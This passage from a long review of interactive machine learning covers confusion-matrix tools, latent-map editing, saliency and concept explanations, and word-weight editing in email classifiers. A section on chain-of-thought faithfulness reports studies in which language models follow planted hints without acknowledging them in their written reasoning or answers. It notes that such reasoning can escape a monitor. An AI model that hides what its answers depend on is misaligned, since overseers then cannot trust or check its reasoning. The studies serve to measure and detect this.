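| 10%, 80%, 10% | Cloudy | Cloudy |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | Sunny | Sunny |

For the second group, the risk of choosing "rain" rises from 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to 3 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.1. The risk of "cloudy" is still 0.7, so the label changes. For the third group, "rain" rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the lowest risk is now "sunny", at 0.7. The confusion matrix changes as follows:

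| True weather | Called rain | Called cloudy | Called sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (20 days) | 18 → 8 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 6 |
| Cloudy (15 days) | 6 → 1 | 8 → 11 | 1 → 3 |
| Sunny (15 days) | 6 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 8 → 11 |

The classifier now labels only one cloudy day as rainy, as the teacher wanted, but it misses ten more rainy days, labels two more cloudy days as sunny, and gets 30 days right overall instead of 34. The penalty is also awkward to set by hand, because changing it has no effect until it passes about 1.67, when ten days change label at once.

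With ManiMatrix, the teacher doesn't have to set costs directly. The teacher clicks an arrow in a cell of the confusion matrix, and the program searches for a set of costs that changes that cell by exactly one while changing the others as little as possible. It colours increased cells green and decreased cells red. If it finds no suitable costs, it displays a message that the request isn't feasible. Clicking down and then up doesn't always restore the original matrix, so the program has an undo command. In a screenshot that Amershi and colleagues reproduce, reducing the number of cloudy days labelled rainy from 6 to 5 also reduced the number of correctly labelled rainy days from 358 to 350. Teachers can see this loss in the full matrix and reject the change, as many would.

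Kapoor and colleagues compared ManiMatrix with a version in which people typed the costs themselves. The 16 participants tried either to match a target matrix or to push certain cells up or down. They took 104 seconds on average with ManiMatrix and 142 with typed costs. Their gains were also larger with ManiMatrix, at 14.4% of the examples in the matrix compared with 9.7%. Going from three classes to six slowed people down significantly only when they typed the costs. *Power to the People* calls the participants machine-learning novices, but all of them had worked on at least one machine-learning project, so the study doesn't establish that beginners could do this.

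Twelve of the 16 participants said the red and green highlighting helped, but it had no measurable effect on their results. The study also measured gains on the same matrix that people were adjusting, so it doesn't show how well the tuned classifiers would do on new examples. Changing the costs only moves the boundaries between classes. If a classifier can't distinguish a cloudy day from a rainy one, the teacher can choose which mistake it makes more often, but would need new examples or features to reduce its errors overall.

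*EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009) used confusion matrices to help users combine several models into one. The test data had 101 classes of image, so each matrix had over 10,000 cells. The program drew each matrix as a heat map and grouped related errors into visible blocks. Users adjusted the weight of each of eight classifiers, and could split the classes into groups with separate weights. Five people with at least some training in machine learning averaged 87.8% accuracy on images held back for testing. The best single classifiers reached about 65%, and the best published combination reached 87.82%.

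Most of this gain probably came from the weights, because the researchers themselves reached 87.3% without splitting the classes. One participant split them too finely, which raised accuracy on the training images but not on the test images. The program ordered each matrix separately to make its blocks stand out, which misled some users into assuming that the same position in two matrices meant the same class.

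### Rearranging a map

An interface can also show how a neural network represents its inputs. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and later layers use that list to classify the input. Inputs with similar representations tend to get the same label. A program can compress each list to two numbers and plot it as a dot, so the teacher can see which inputs the network treats as similar.

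*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp et al., 2025) lets the teacher rearrange such a map during training. Each dot is coloured by its true class, and misclassified dots have a black border. The teacher pauses training and drags single dots or whole classes. HILL then compares the old and new arrangements by the centre of each class, its spread, and the distances between classes. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. HILL adds a second penalty for departing from the teacher's arrangement and balances the two with a setting called alpha, which Geissler and colleagues fixed at 0.5.

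Fourteen people used HILL on a set of small photographs and on recordings from wearable sensors. The network for each dataset had already trained for 25 passes through the data, and participants could intervene at four points after that. Accuracy reached 87.3% on the photographs, 1.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, and 75% on the sensor data, about 2.2 points higher. These figures appear to describe the best runs. They also come from the validation data whose results participants saw as they worked, so they may be somewhat high.

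Even the worst runs beat ordinary training, which Geissler and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust. But the improvement may have come from tidier clusters rather than from human judgement. Most participants pulled each class together and pushed the classes apart, and a program could add a penalty for loose or overlapping classes without asking anyone. The study did not include that comparison, so it can't rule out this explanation. Participants also disagreed about what to do. Some moved similar classes together, and one, after separating them didn't help, wondered, "what happens if I do the exact opposite?"

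Part of the difficulty is that a flat map distorts distances. Two dots can overlap even though their representations are far apart, just as two aircraft at different heights can cast a shadow on the same spot. On a flat surface, at most three points can be equally far from one another, so if a network has made ten classes equally distinct, the map must place some pairs closer than others. A teacher who sees "bird" beside "airplane" may then pull apart two classes that the network already separates well.

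Common mapping methods such as t-SNE and UMAP can also give a different layout each time they run, so a dot may move when the network hasn't changed. HILL avoids this by fixing the projection after the first pass through the data, so that a dot's movement reflects a change in the network. But the network has learned very little by then, and the fixed projection may flatten differences it learns later.

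### Right answers for the wrong reason

When Fogarty and colleagues let people choose their own concepts, some of the results were surprisingly good. One person trained a rule for "sports action shots", although CueFlik measures only visual properties. The researchers suggest that action shots among the results for "football" may tend to be close-ups, with little of the field's colour and a large patch of a player's jersey. A rule that picks out jerseys would rank those pictures correctly and produce a clean confusion matrix and a tidy cluster on a map, but it would probably fail on pictures of swimmers. Such a rule would be relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else.

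Seeing more outputs helps only if they include a case where the shortcut fails. CueFlik's users could apply a rule to a new search, and the rules often still worked. People who carried one rule through three related searches gave it 17.4 examples on average, compared with 24.2 when they started afresh each time, with no significant difference in quality. But to discover a shortcut, the teacher has to think of a search where it fails, and correct results don't show which search that is.

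Some participants trained a good visual rule in CueFlik, then tried to refine it with pictures that had the right subject but looked different. The ranking changed in ways they couldn't predict, because they thought they were teaching CueFlik about the subject of the pictures while it was adjusting the weights on colour and shape.

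## Showing the model's reasons

In machine learning, an explanation shows what a model's output depended on, such as the words that led an email program to file a message under "hockey". It could reveal a shortcut before the teacher comes across a case where the shortcut fails. If CueFlik had displayed how much weight it put on colour, the person who trained the rule for sports action shots might have noticed that the rule had little to do with action.

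Shortcuts are common, and ordinary testing tends to miss them. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network that learned to detect hip fractures from X-rays partly by recognising which type of scanner took the picture. Its accuracy on test images would not reveal this, because test data often contain the same shortcuts as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). The errors appear when a hospital with different scanners starts using the network.

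### How programs produce explanations

Feature weights are the most direct kind of explanation because they are the numbers the model calculates with. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, display them for a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in an email as a separate piece of evidence. The classifier estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

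(times the word appears in the folder + 1) / (total words in the folder + number of distinct words in all folders)

Suppose the hockey and baseball folders hold the same number of emails and 1,500 words each, with 500 distinct words between them. "Goalie" appears 19 times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. The classifier adds 1 to each word's count in each folder, so the probabilities for "goalie" are 20/2,000 and 1/2,000, a ratio of 20 to 1. "Game" appears 39 times under hockey and 19 times under baseball, a ratio of 2 to 1 after the same adjustment. If a new email contains each word once and no other words the classifier knows, the classifier multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 40 to 1 for hockey, or a 98% probability. The display prints both words in the hockey folder's colour, with "goalie" larger.

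Weld and Bansal (2018) argue in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that a model is intelligible if a person can predict how changing an input would change the output. The word ratios meet this definition because a person can work out that removing "goalie" would lower the odds to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%.

A single weight can't describe an effect that rises and then falls, so some models learn a curve for each feature and add up the curves. Weld and Bansal describe one that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. One of its graphs showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk, which any doctor would find odd. The researchers concluded that asthma patients in the data had probably done better because they received prompt, aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on test data but could have badly underestimated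 the risk to an asthma patient who had not had that care. A doctor could have found the problem without suspecting asthma in advance, because the model had only 56 components to look through.

An image classifier has no such list, because it takes in thousands of pixels and the effect of each one depends on the others. A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that mattered for one image. The simplest version calculates, for each pixel, how fast the score for a class would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows the size of this rate, which is called the gradient.

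The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and the score is 2x up to a maximum of 1. At full brightness, a slight change in x has no effect on the score, so the gradient is 0 and the map leaves the pixel blank. Yet blacking out the pixel would reduce the score from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiplies by the change in brightness. Here the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the pixel gets credit for the whole score. Another method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Two methods can therefore produce different maps for the same model and image.

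Concept activation tests whether a model's output is sensitive to a concept that a person supplies, such as "hospital tag". The person collects images that contain a tag, and the program finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other images. It then calculates whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class. Another method ranks training examples by influence, which is how much the model's error on one test image would change if the example had more weight in training.

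A program can also train a simple model to imitate a complicated one, then explain the simple one. The music recommender in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. To get a shorter explanation, the researchers recorded the 100 trees' predictions for the training songs and trained a single tree to reproduce them. They also trained a tree that used only one feature. Other simple models imitate the complicated one only near one input. LIME, a widely used method, does this for a photograph by hiding different patches, recording how the output changes, and fitting a weight to each patch. In a well-known demonstration, it showed that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

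Language models can offer something that looks more like a human explanation by writing out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. A model generates this text as it generates any other, predicting each piece from the question and everything written so far. The reasoning can affect the answer because it comes first. But it is an output of the network, not the result of a separate procedure that inspects the network, so it may leave out what the answer depended on.

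### Soundness, completeness and length

Kulesza and colleagues judge explanations by their soundness, which is how accurately each part describes the model, and their completeness, which is how much of the model the explanation covers. They summarise these as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth".

Both make explanations longer. Their 2015 paper gives the example of a model with 10,000 features, explained by the 10 that matter most for each prediction. Suppose the features are words, and an email contains 310 of them. The ten largest weights are +0.5 each, where positive numbers favour hockey, for a total of +5. The other 300 are −0.02 each, for a total of −6. The sum is −1, so the classifier predicts baseball, but the display lists only ten words that favour hockey. Every weight shown is correct, so the explanation is sound, but it leaves out the 300 words that led to the baseball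 prediction.

The designer could instead cover all emails with a simple rule, such as "baseball unless the email contains 'goalie'". This explanation fits on one line but is no longer sound, because the model doesn't use that rule to classify emails. An explanation that was both sound and complete would have to include all 10,000 weights, which few people would read.

In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues tested whether soundness or completeness matters more. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations, with paper explanations that varied in both qualities, and scored how well each person understood the recommender. They expected medium levels of both to work best, but most people who received those explanations scored near the bottom. Three of the four highest scorers had the soundest and most complete explanations. The researchers concluded that completeness matters more, although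 people found very unsound explanations harder to follow and lost trust in them. With 17 people in four groups, that ranking is tentative. The explanations also covered only a few song features, such as tempo and energy, so the study doesn't show that people could cope with thousands of features.

Even short, exact explanations may not be enough to help people find a model's mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see the weights of a model that predicted house prices still had difficulty spotting its errors.

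### Teaching people how a recommender works

The clearest evidence that people can learn how such a system works comes from a study that used a human tutor. In *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), 62 people used an internet radio program, AuPair, for five days. They could rate songs, say that one was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid artists matching a description. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. About half had another 15 minutes on how the program chose music, including how it used the words people apply to artists to measure how similar those artists were. Someone who understood this would know that a rare word such as "Merseybeat" steers the program better than a common one such as "oldies".

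The researchers tested understanding with six multiple-choice questions about how to get a desired result, and weighted each answer by the person's confidence. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on the first day (p = 0.004) and on the fifth (p < 0.001). Neither group's score changed significantly between those days, so using the program taught people little about how it worked. Yet those without the lesson became more confident that they understood it. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the other group's 5.3.

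It is less clear that understanding led to better radio stations. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists (p = 0.129), and people's final level of understanding did not predict their satisfaction. The paper instead emphasises how much each person's understanding improved over the five days. People who improved more were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation. The link between improvement and satisfaction just missed significance (p = 0.053). It is also uncertain whether better understanding made the adjustments more effective, or whether people who got good results paid more attention to how they got them.

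The extra lesson did not make the program feel harder to use. Of the 30 people who had it, 22 ended the study more confident with unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 others. Kulesza and colleagues report this as significant because 22 of 30 is more than half. A direct comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the lesson may not have caused the difference. Unlike a display, a tutor can also answer questions and notice confusion. Kulesza and colleagues later put explanations on the screen in EluciDebug, an email program that also lets people edit the word weights.

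### Finding a mistake in written steps

If a model writes out its reasoning, the layout may affect whether a reader notices an error. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with grade-school word problems. They recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four for answering unusually quickly or slowly. Each of the remaining 125 saw ten solutions in one of four formats:

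- **Plain text** set out the solution in ordinary paragraphs.
- **Interactive text** displayed one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- **Interactive code** turned each step into a line of simple code that the reader could play through.
- **An interactive graph** drew each quantity as a box, with arrows for the calculations connecting them.

The three interactive formats also showed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a unit conversion mistake. Participants judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, named the faulty step.

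| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Comparing four formats in pairs gives six chances of a false positive, so Zhou and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter. After the correction, participants still judged solutions more accurately with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text (p = 0.047 for interactive text, 0.023 for code and 0.003 for the graph). They also located the error more accurately. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that the graph is the best of them. No difference in response time was significant after the correction,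 although Zhou and colleagues write in the abstract that interactive formats led to faster responses.

The paper reports the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for judging solutions, locating errors and time. Three different measurements would almost never give identical values, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The mix of solutions is also a problem, because only one of the ten each person judged was correct. Someone who marked all ten as wrong would score 90%, more than any group averaged. Having to name the faulty step makes this strategy less of a worry, but one correct solution per person provides little evidence about how often a format leads people to reject correct work.

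The advantage over plain text may also have little to do with interaction. A printed page with the problem alongside, a short summary and coloured numbers might have worked just as well, but the study did not test one.

The solutions had four to seven steps and at most one planted error, and participants had reason to expect errors. A current model's output can run to many pages, its mistakes may be rare, and one wrong assumption may affect every later step without any line looking wrong. A reader has to decide where to look, and a graph of several hundred boxes might not help.

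### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The students in Zhou's study could recognise an error because they knew arithmetic. A shortcut is harder to recognise, since the teacher may not know the feature the model is relying on exists. Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether explanations would reveal them.

One classifier sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. In the training data, the researchers added a hospital tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They confirmed that the classifier had learned to rely on the tag by adding it to X-rays the classifier had placed in other classes and counting how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They considered a model reliant on the tag if its answer switched more than 85% of the time, and clean if it switched less than 10%. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of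 stripes or a blurred background instead.

The researchers compared saliency maps on a scale where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. When they gave the faulty classifier a tagged X-ray, its maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. So a person who suspects that a classifier relies on the tag can check its saliency map for a tagged image. But a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. The clean classifier ignored the tag, yet its maps of tagged X-rays still partly highlighted it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map.

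A person who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. On these images, three of the four mapping methods gave only weakly similar maps for the faulty and clean classifiers, so the shortcut did affect the maps. But someone checking a single model has no clean version to compare it with. Concept activation also requires a person to suspect the tag, since it tests only the concepts they think of. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

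Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
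|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, all the explanations, including the concept scores, lowered its rating from 4 to 3, which would still leave many people willing to use it. The influential training examples lowered the clean model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

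These results date from 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with people. Later work has concentrated on the explanation methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also used a model with a planted shortcut, and found that some saliency methods identified it better than others. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) addresses the harder case of unknown shortcuts. Its method, BEE, searches a model's weights for shortcuts and names them without needing an example where the shortcut fails. A list of candidates would address the weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found, because the teacher would no longer have to think of the tag first. The teacher would still have to decide which candidates were shortcuts, and that depends on the task. For example, snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf but is good evidence that a photograph was taken in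 winter.

### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also misread an explanation that is perfectly sound. Each kind answers a particular question, and users often have a different one. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They used three explanations of an applicant's score:

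- **Feature importance** gives the number of points that each of the applicant's details added to or took from the score.
- **A counterfactual** gives a small set of changes that would have produced a different outcome.
- **A response curve** plots how the score would change if one detail varied and the others stayed the same.

In interviews, nine people with no training in machine learning answered questions using one explanation at a time. They usually read the displayed information correctly, but when the explanation didn't contain the answer, they seldom said so. All nine took the steepness or shape of a response curve as a sign of how important the feature had been. Four assumed that if a feature had lowered the score, its contribution also showed which way to change the feature.

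Both of these reasonable-sounding inferences can be wrong. Suppose the score rises by 2 points for each percentage point of on-time payments and by 1 point for each year of credit history. An applicant has an average payment record but six fewer years of history than average. Compared with an average applicant's score, the payment record contributed nothing, although its curve is steeper, while the short history lowered the score by 6 points. Or suppose the score peaks at three loans. An applicant with one loan and another with five could both lose 4 points, but the first should take out more loans and the second should pay some off.

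Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. People tended to settle on one favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation had the same problem, because it never told people that their earlier interpretation was mistaken.

The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and supplies one that can. In an online study, 316 people saw either feature importance or response curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note about it, a second could also use a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without using the chatbot. For six of them, the correct response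 was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people answered correctly.

| Help received | Feature importance | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped, but people who received only that still got at least half of these questions wrong. People with the full version also did better than the first group on questions the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. Practice may explain part of the gain over the first group, because chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which took six or seven minutes. Practice is less likely to explain the difference between the two chatbot groups,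 which spent similar amounts of time. The online study had no group whose chatbot gave the second explanation without stating the limits of the first, so the evidence that both parts are necessary comes partly from nine interviews.

During practice, 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. Someone teaching a model would have similar questions about what to change, and feature importance alone doesn't answer them.

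### Does written reasoning match the computation?

An explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the output. The term overlaps with soundness, and researchers use it most often for written reasoning. Word weights in a naive Bayes classifier are faithful because the classifier calculates with them. Researchers have to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

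The usual test, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used in 2025, plants a hint:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. A judge checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which it does.

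Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average rate was 53.9%.

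These rates also depend on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search counted 74.4% as faithful. Adding a panel of language models raised this to 82.6%, while a stricter judge, which required the hint to play a real part in the stated reasoning, gave 69.7%. For one model, two of the judges differed by 30.6 percentage points. The 2025 test used another judge, so the higher rates in 2026 don't establish that models have become more faithful since then.

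A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains. Either way, a teacher who reads only the answer will usually see no acknowledgement of the hint. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary can also leave the hint out.

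Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Shortcuts are like helpful hints in that they lead to the right answer on the training data. If this pattern holds more widely, written reasoning may therefore omit them, which would make them harder to find.

Another test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal representations. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before a model had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint. These probes did as well as a language model that read the complete text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better still. Some of what determines the answer is therefore present before the first written step. But a probe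 has to learn from examples where the researcher already knows about the hint, so, like concept activation, it can't be used to look for an influence that nobody has thought of.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and others cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Where the effect was small, a teacher who corrected a faulty step would have been correcting text that the answer barely depended on. Similarly, training that penalises what a model writes may change the text without changing the behaviour.

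Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. Baker and others, whom Young also cites, argue that the text only has to correlate with the behaviour a monitor is looking for. A suspicious sentence is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since the models in these tests often used a hint without mentioning it.

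## Correcting the model's features and reasons

A label gives the learner the right answer without the reason for it. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who files a message about hockey from her colleague Bob under "sports". She can only hope that the email program learns from the topic and not the sender. If the program showed the words it relies on, she could correct those directly, for instance by removing "Bob" and giving more weight to "hockey".

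People seem to want to give feedback like this. In 2007, Simone Stumpf and colleagues showed people a paper mock-up of an email classifier with explanations of its predictions, and asked how they would fix its mistakes. People named the right folder, but also suggested which words the classifier should use and how much each should count. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) notes that people had no difficulty giving plenty of this feedback.

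Stumpf's group went on to build a working version and measured how people's corrections affected its accuracy. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) report in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* that even very simple corrections could improve the predictions, but that some people's corrections made the predictions worse.

### Changing a word's weight

EluciDebug, the email program that Kulesza and colleagues tested in 2015, displays the word weights of a naive Bayes classifier and lets the teacher change them. Where the classifier would normally add 1 to a word's count, EluciDebug adds an adjustable number p. The probability of a word w in a folder c is then

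Pr(w|c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. The program shows a bar for each word in each folder. Dragging the bar up raises p, as if the word had appeared more often.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each with a p of 1. The table shows what happens when the teacher raises one word's p to 11, first with a little training data and then with ten times as much.

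| Appearances of the word | p = 1 | p = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 3/110 = 2.7% | 13/120 = 10.8% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 21/1,010 = 2.1% | 31/1,020 = 3.0% |

Adding ten imaginary appearances to 100 real ones has a large effect, but adding them to 1,000 has a small one. With a fixed p, the teacher's correction would fade as they labelled more messages. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling p as the counts grow, keeping p in the same ratio to F and the sum of p in the same ratio to the sum of F. With ten times the data, p becomes 110 and the sum of p becomes 200, so the probability is 130/1,200, which is still 10.8%. In effect, the correction multiplies the word's observed frequency by about 5.4, however many messages the teacher labels.

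Kulesza and colleagues did this because one of their group's earlier prototypes had combined the person's weight for a word with the classifier's own estimate, and people were frustrated that the classifier didn't seem to do what they told it. But a correction that never fades is a disadvantage when the teacher is wrong, because later labels can't outweigh the mistake and the teacher has to notice and reverse it. EluciDebug helps by marking every prediction the last action changed and by providing unlimited undo.

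### Deciding which word to change

People who can adjust the weight of any word still have to choose which words to adjust. In the 2011 study, Kulesza and colleagues observed 22 students with no background in computer science, who worked in pairs so that they would talk through their work. The pairs had 40 minutes to sort 50 messages into five folders, using a program that let them adjust the weights of about 6,000 words. The program did not learn from the messages they filed by hand, so they could improve it only by changing these weights.

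The pairs got stuck an average of 29 times while filing only about 16 messages. In 40% of these cases, they did not know which word to change. One pair rejected "working" for the folder of résumés because it "could be used for anything really", then considered "scheduling" and "scientist" with no more success. In another 28%, they could not work out how a change had affected the other predictions, or why it had no effect. People had little trouble with the controls themselves, as only 12% of cases concerned which way to move a bar, or how far. They got stuck as often at the end of the session as at the beginning.

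Of people's requests for information, 42% were for specific advice about what to change. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the program could point out the words most likely to alter a prediction. This would help people who are stuck, but it could also mislead them, because a word that would move a message into the right folder is not necessarily a reason it belongs there. A teacher in a hurry could create a new shortcut.

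EluciDebug takes a simpler approach and starts with only ten words. It chooses the words with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a message contains a word reduces uncertainty about which folder the message belongs in. In tests without users, classifiers with ten of these words did about as well as classifiers with 50.

### Words against labels

For the 2015 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. One group could only label messages, while the other could also see the explanations and add, remove or adjust words.

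The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For hockey, precision is the share of messages in the hockey folder that belong there, and recall is the share of all hockey messages that the classifier puts there. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 give an F1 of 0.85. If recall falls to 0.1, F1 falls to 0.18, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by filing only the few messages it classifies with high confidence.

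| | Labels only | Words and labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37 | 40 |
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 in the program | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word as a feature | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

In the program itself, the people who could edit words built better classifiers than those who couldn't, with about a quarter as many labels. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. Each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much as an action in the other group.

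The program had limited the label-only group's classifiers to ten words, while the other group's had ended with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues therefore retrained everyone's classifiers with all the words in the labelled messages as features. This reversed the result, with the label-only group scoring 0.94 and the other group 0.87 (fourth row of the table).

The retraining used only people's labels, not their word edits. The 47 labels from the word-editing group produced an F1 of 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 the group had reached in the program with labels and word edits together. So the ten-word limit, which made the program easier to understand, may explain much of the label-only group's poor result.

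Word edits also took longer. Over 30 minutes, the word-editing group acted about every 17 seconds and the label-only group about every 10. When Kulesza and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, the label-only group never did better, with either set of features. Editing words is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as when Alice sets up a folder for a project that has just started. With a thousand easily labelled messages, labelling works at least as well. The tools for editing words may also have discouraged people from labelling. Three people in the word-editing group labelled nothing, while everyone in the label-only group labelled at least 56 messages.

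The 52% higher mental-model score is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. In the test, the researchers showed people three short messages, said the software had learned only from these, and asked why it would assign each of 12 new messages to one topic or the other. The word-editing group also received a chart of the important words, like the one in the program. Most of this group's advantage came from questions about words with no obvious link to the topic, which its members could look up in the chart. They averaged 6.8 points out of 8 on these questions, and the other group averaged 2.8. Neither group understood well that the number of messages in a folder also affects the prediction. The word-editing group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on that part, and the other group 0.6.

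### Describing a topic in keywords

EluciDebug's classifier uses words as its features. A modern language model instead turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and documents with similar meanings get similar embeddings. *KeySI* (Zhu, Chen and Faust, 2026) still lets the teacher correct the embeddings with keywords. It uses the keywords to find documents, then trains the model on those documents.

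Someone studying the risk factors for COVID-19 might put "nicotine", "smoking" and "smoker" in one group, and "cancer", "tumour" and "chemotherapy" in another. Words about other topics go into a group called Exclude. KeySI collects the documents that contain each group's words and then discards the doubtful ones, because a search for "baseball" also finds crime reports about vandals with baseball bats. It calculates a centre for each group from the embeddings of its documents, and leaves out any document whose similarities to the two closest centres are nearly equal. For example, it leaves out a crime report that scores 0.42 for sports and 0.40 for politics, because the gap is only 0.02. KeySI then retrains the model to bring documents in the same group closer together and push different groups apart.

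In one test, the researchers added an irrelevant word to every group. Discarding doubtful documents raised the share of correct documents among those kept by 12 to 21 percentage points, but it also removed 6% to 17% of the correct documents.

Eight people compared KeySI, which uses keywords, with an interface in which they dragged documents into clusters on a map. They had up to ten minutes with each to describe two topics. Everyone finished with keywords, in an average of 3.35 minutes. Two people did not finish with documents, and the average was 7.30 minutes if those two are counted as taking ten. All eight preferred keywords overall and rated the workload lower. Five thought documents were better for understanding the topics, but with only eight people, this is not evidence of a general preference.

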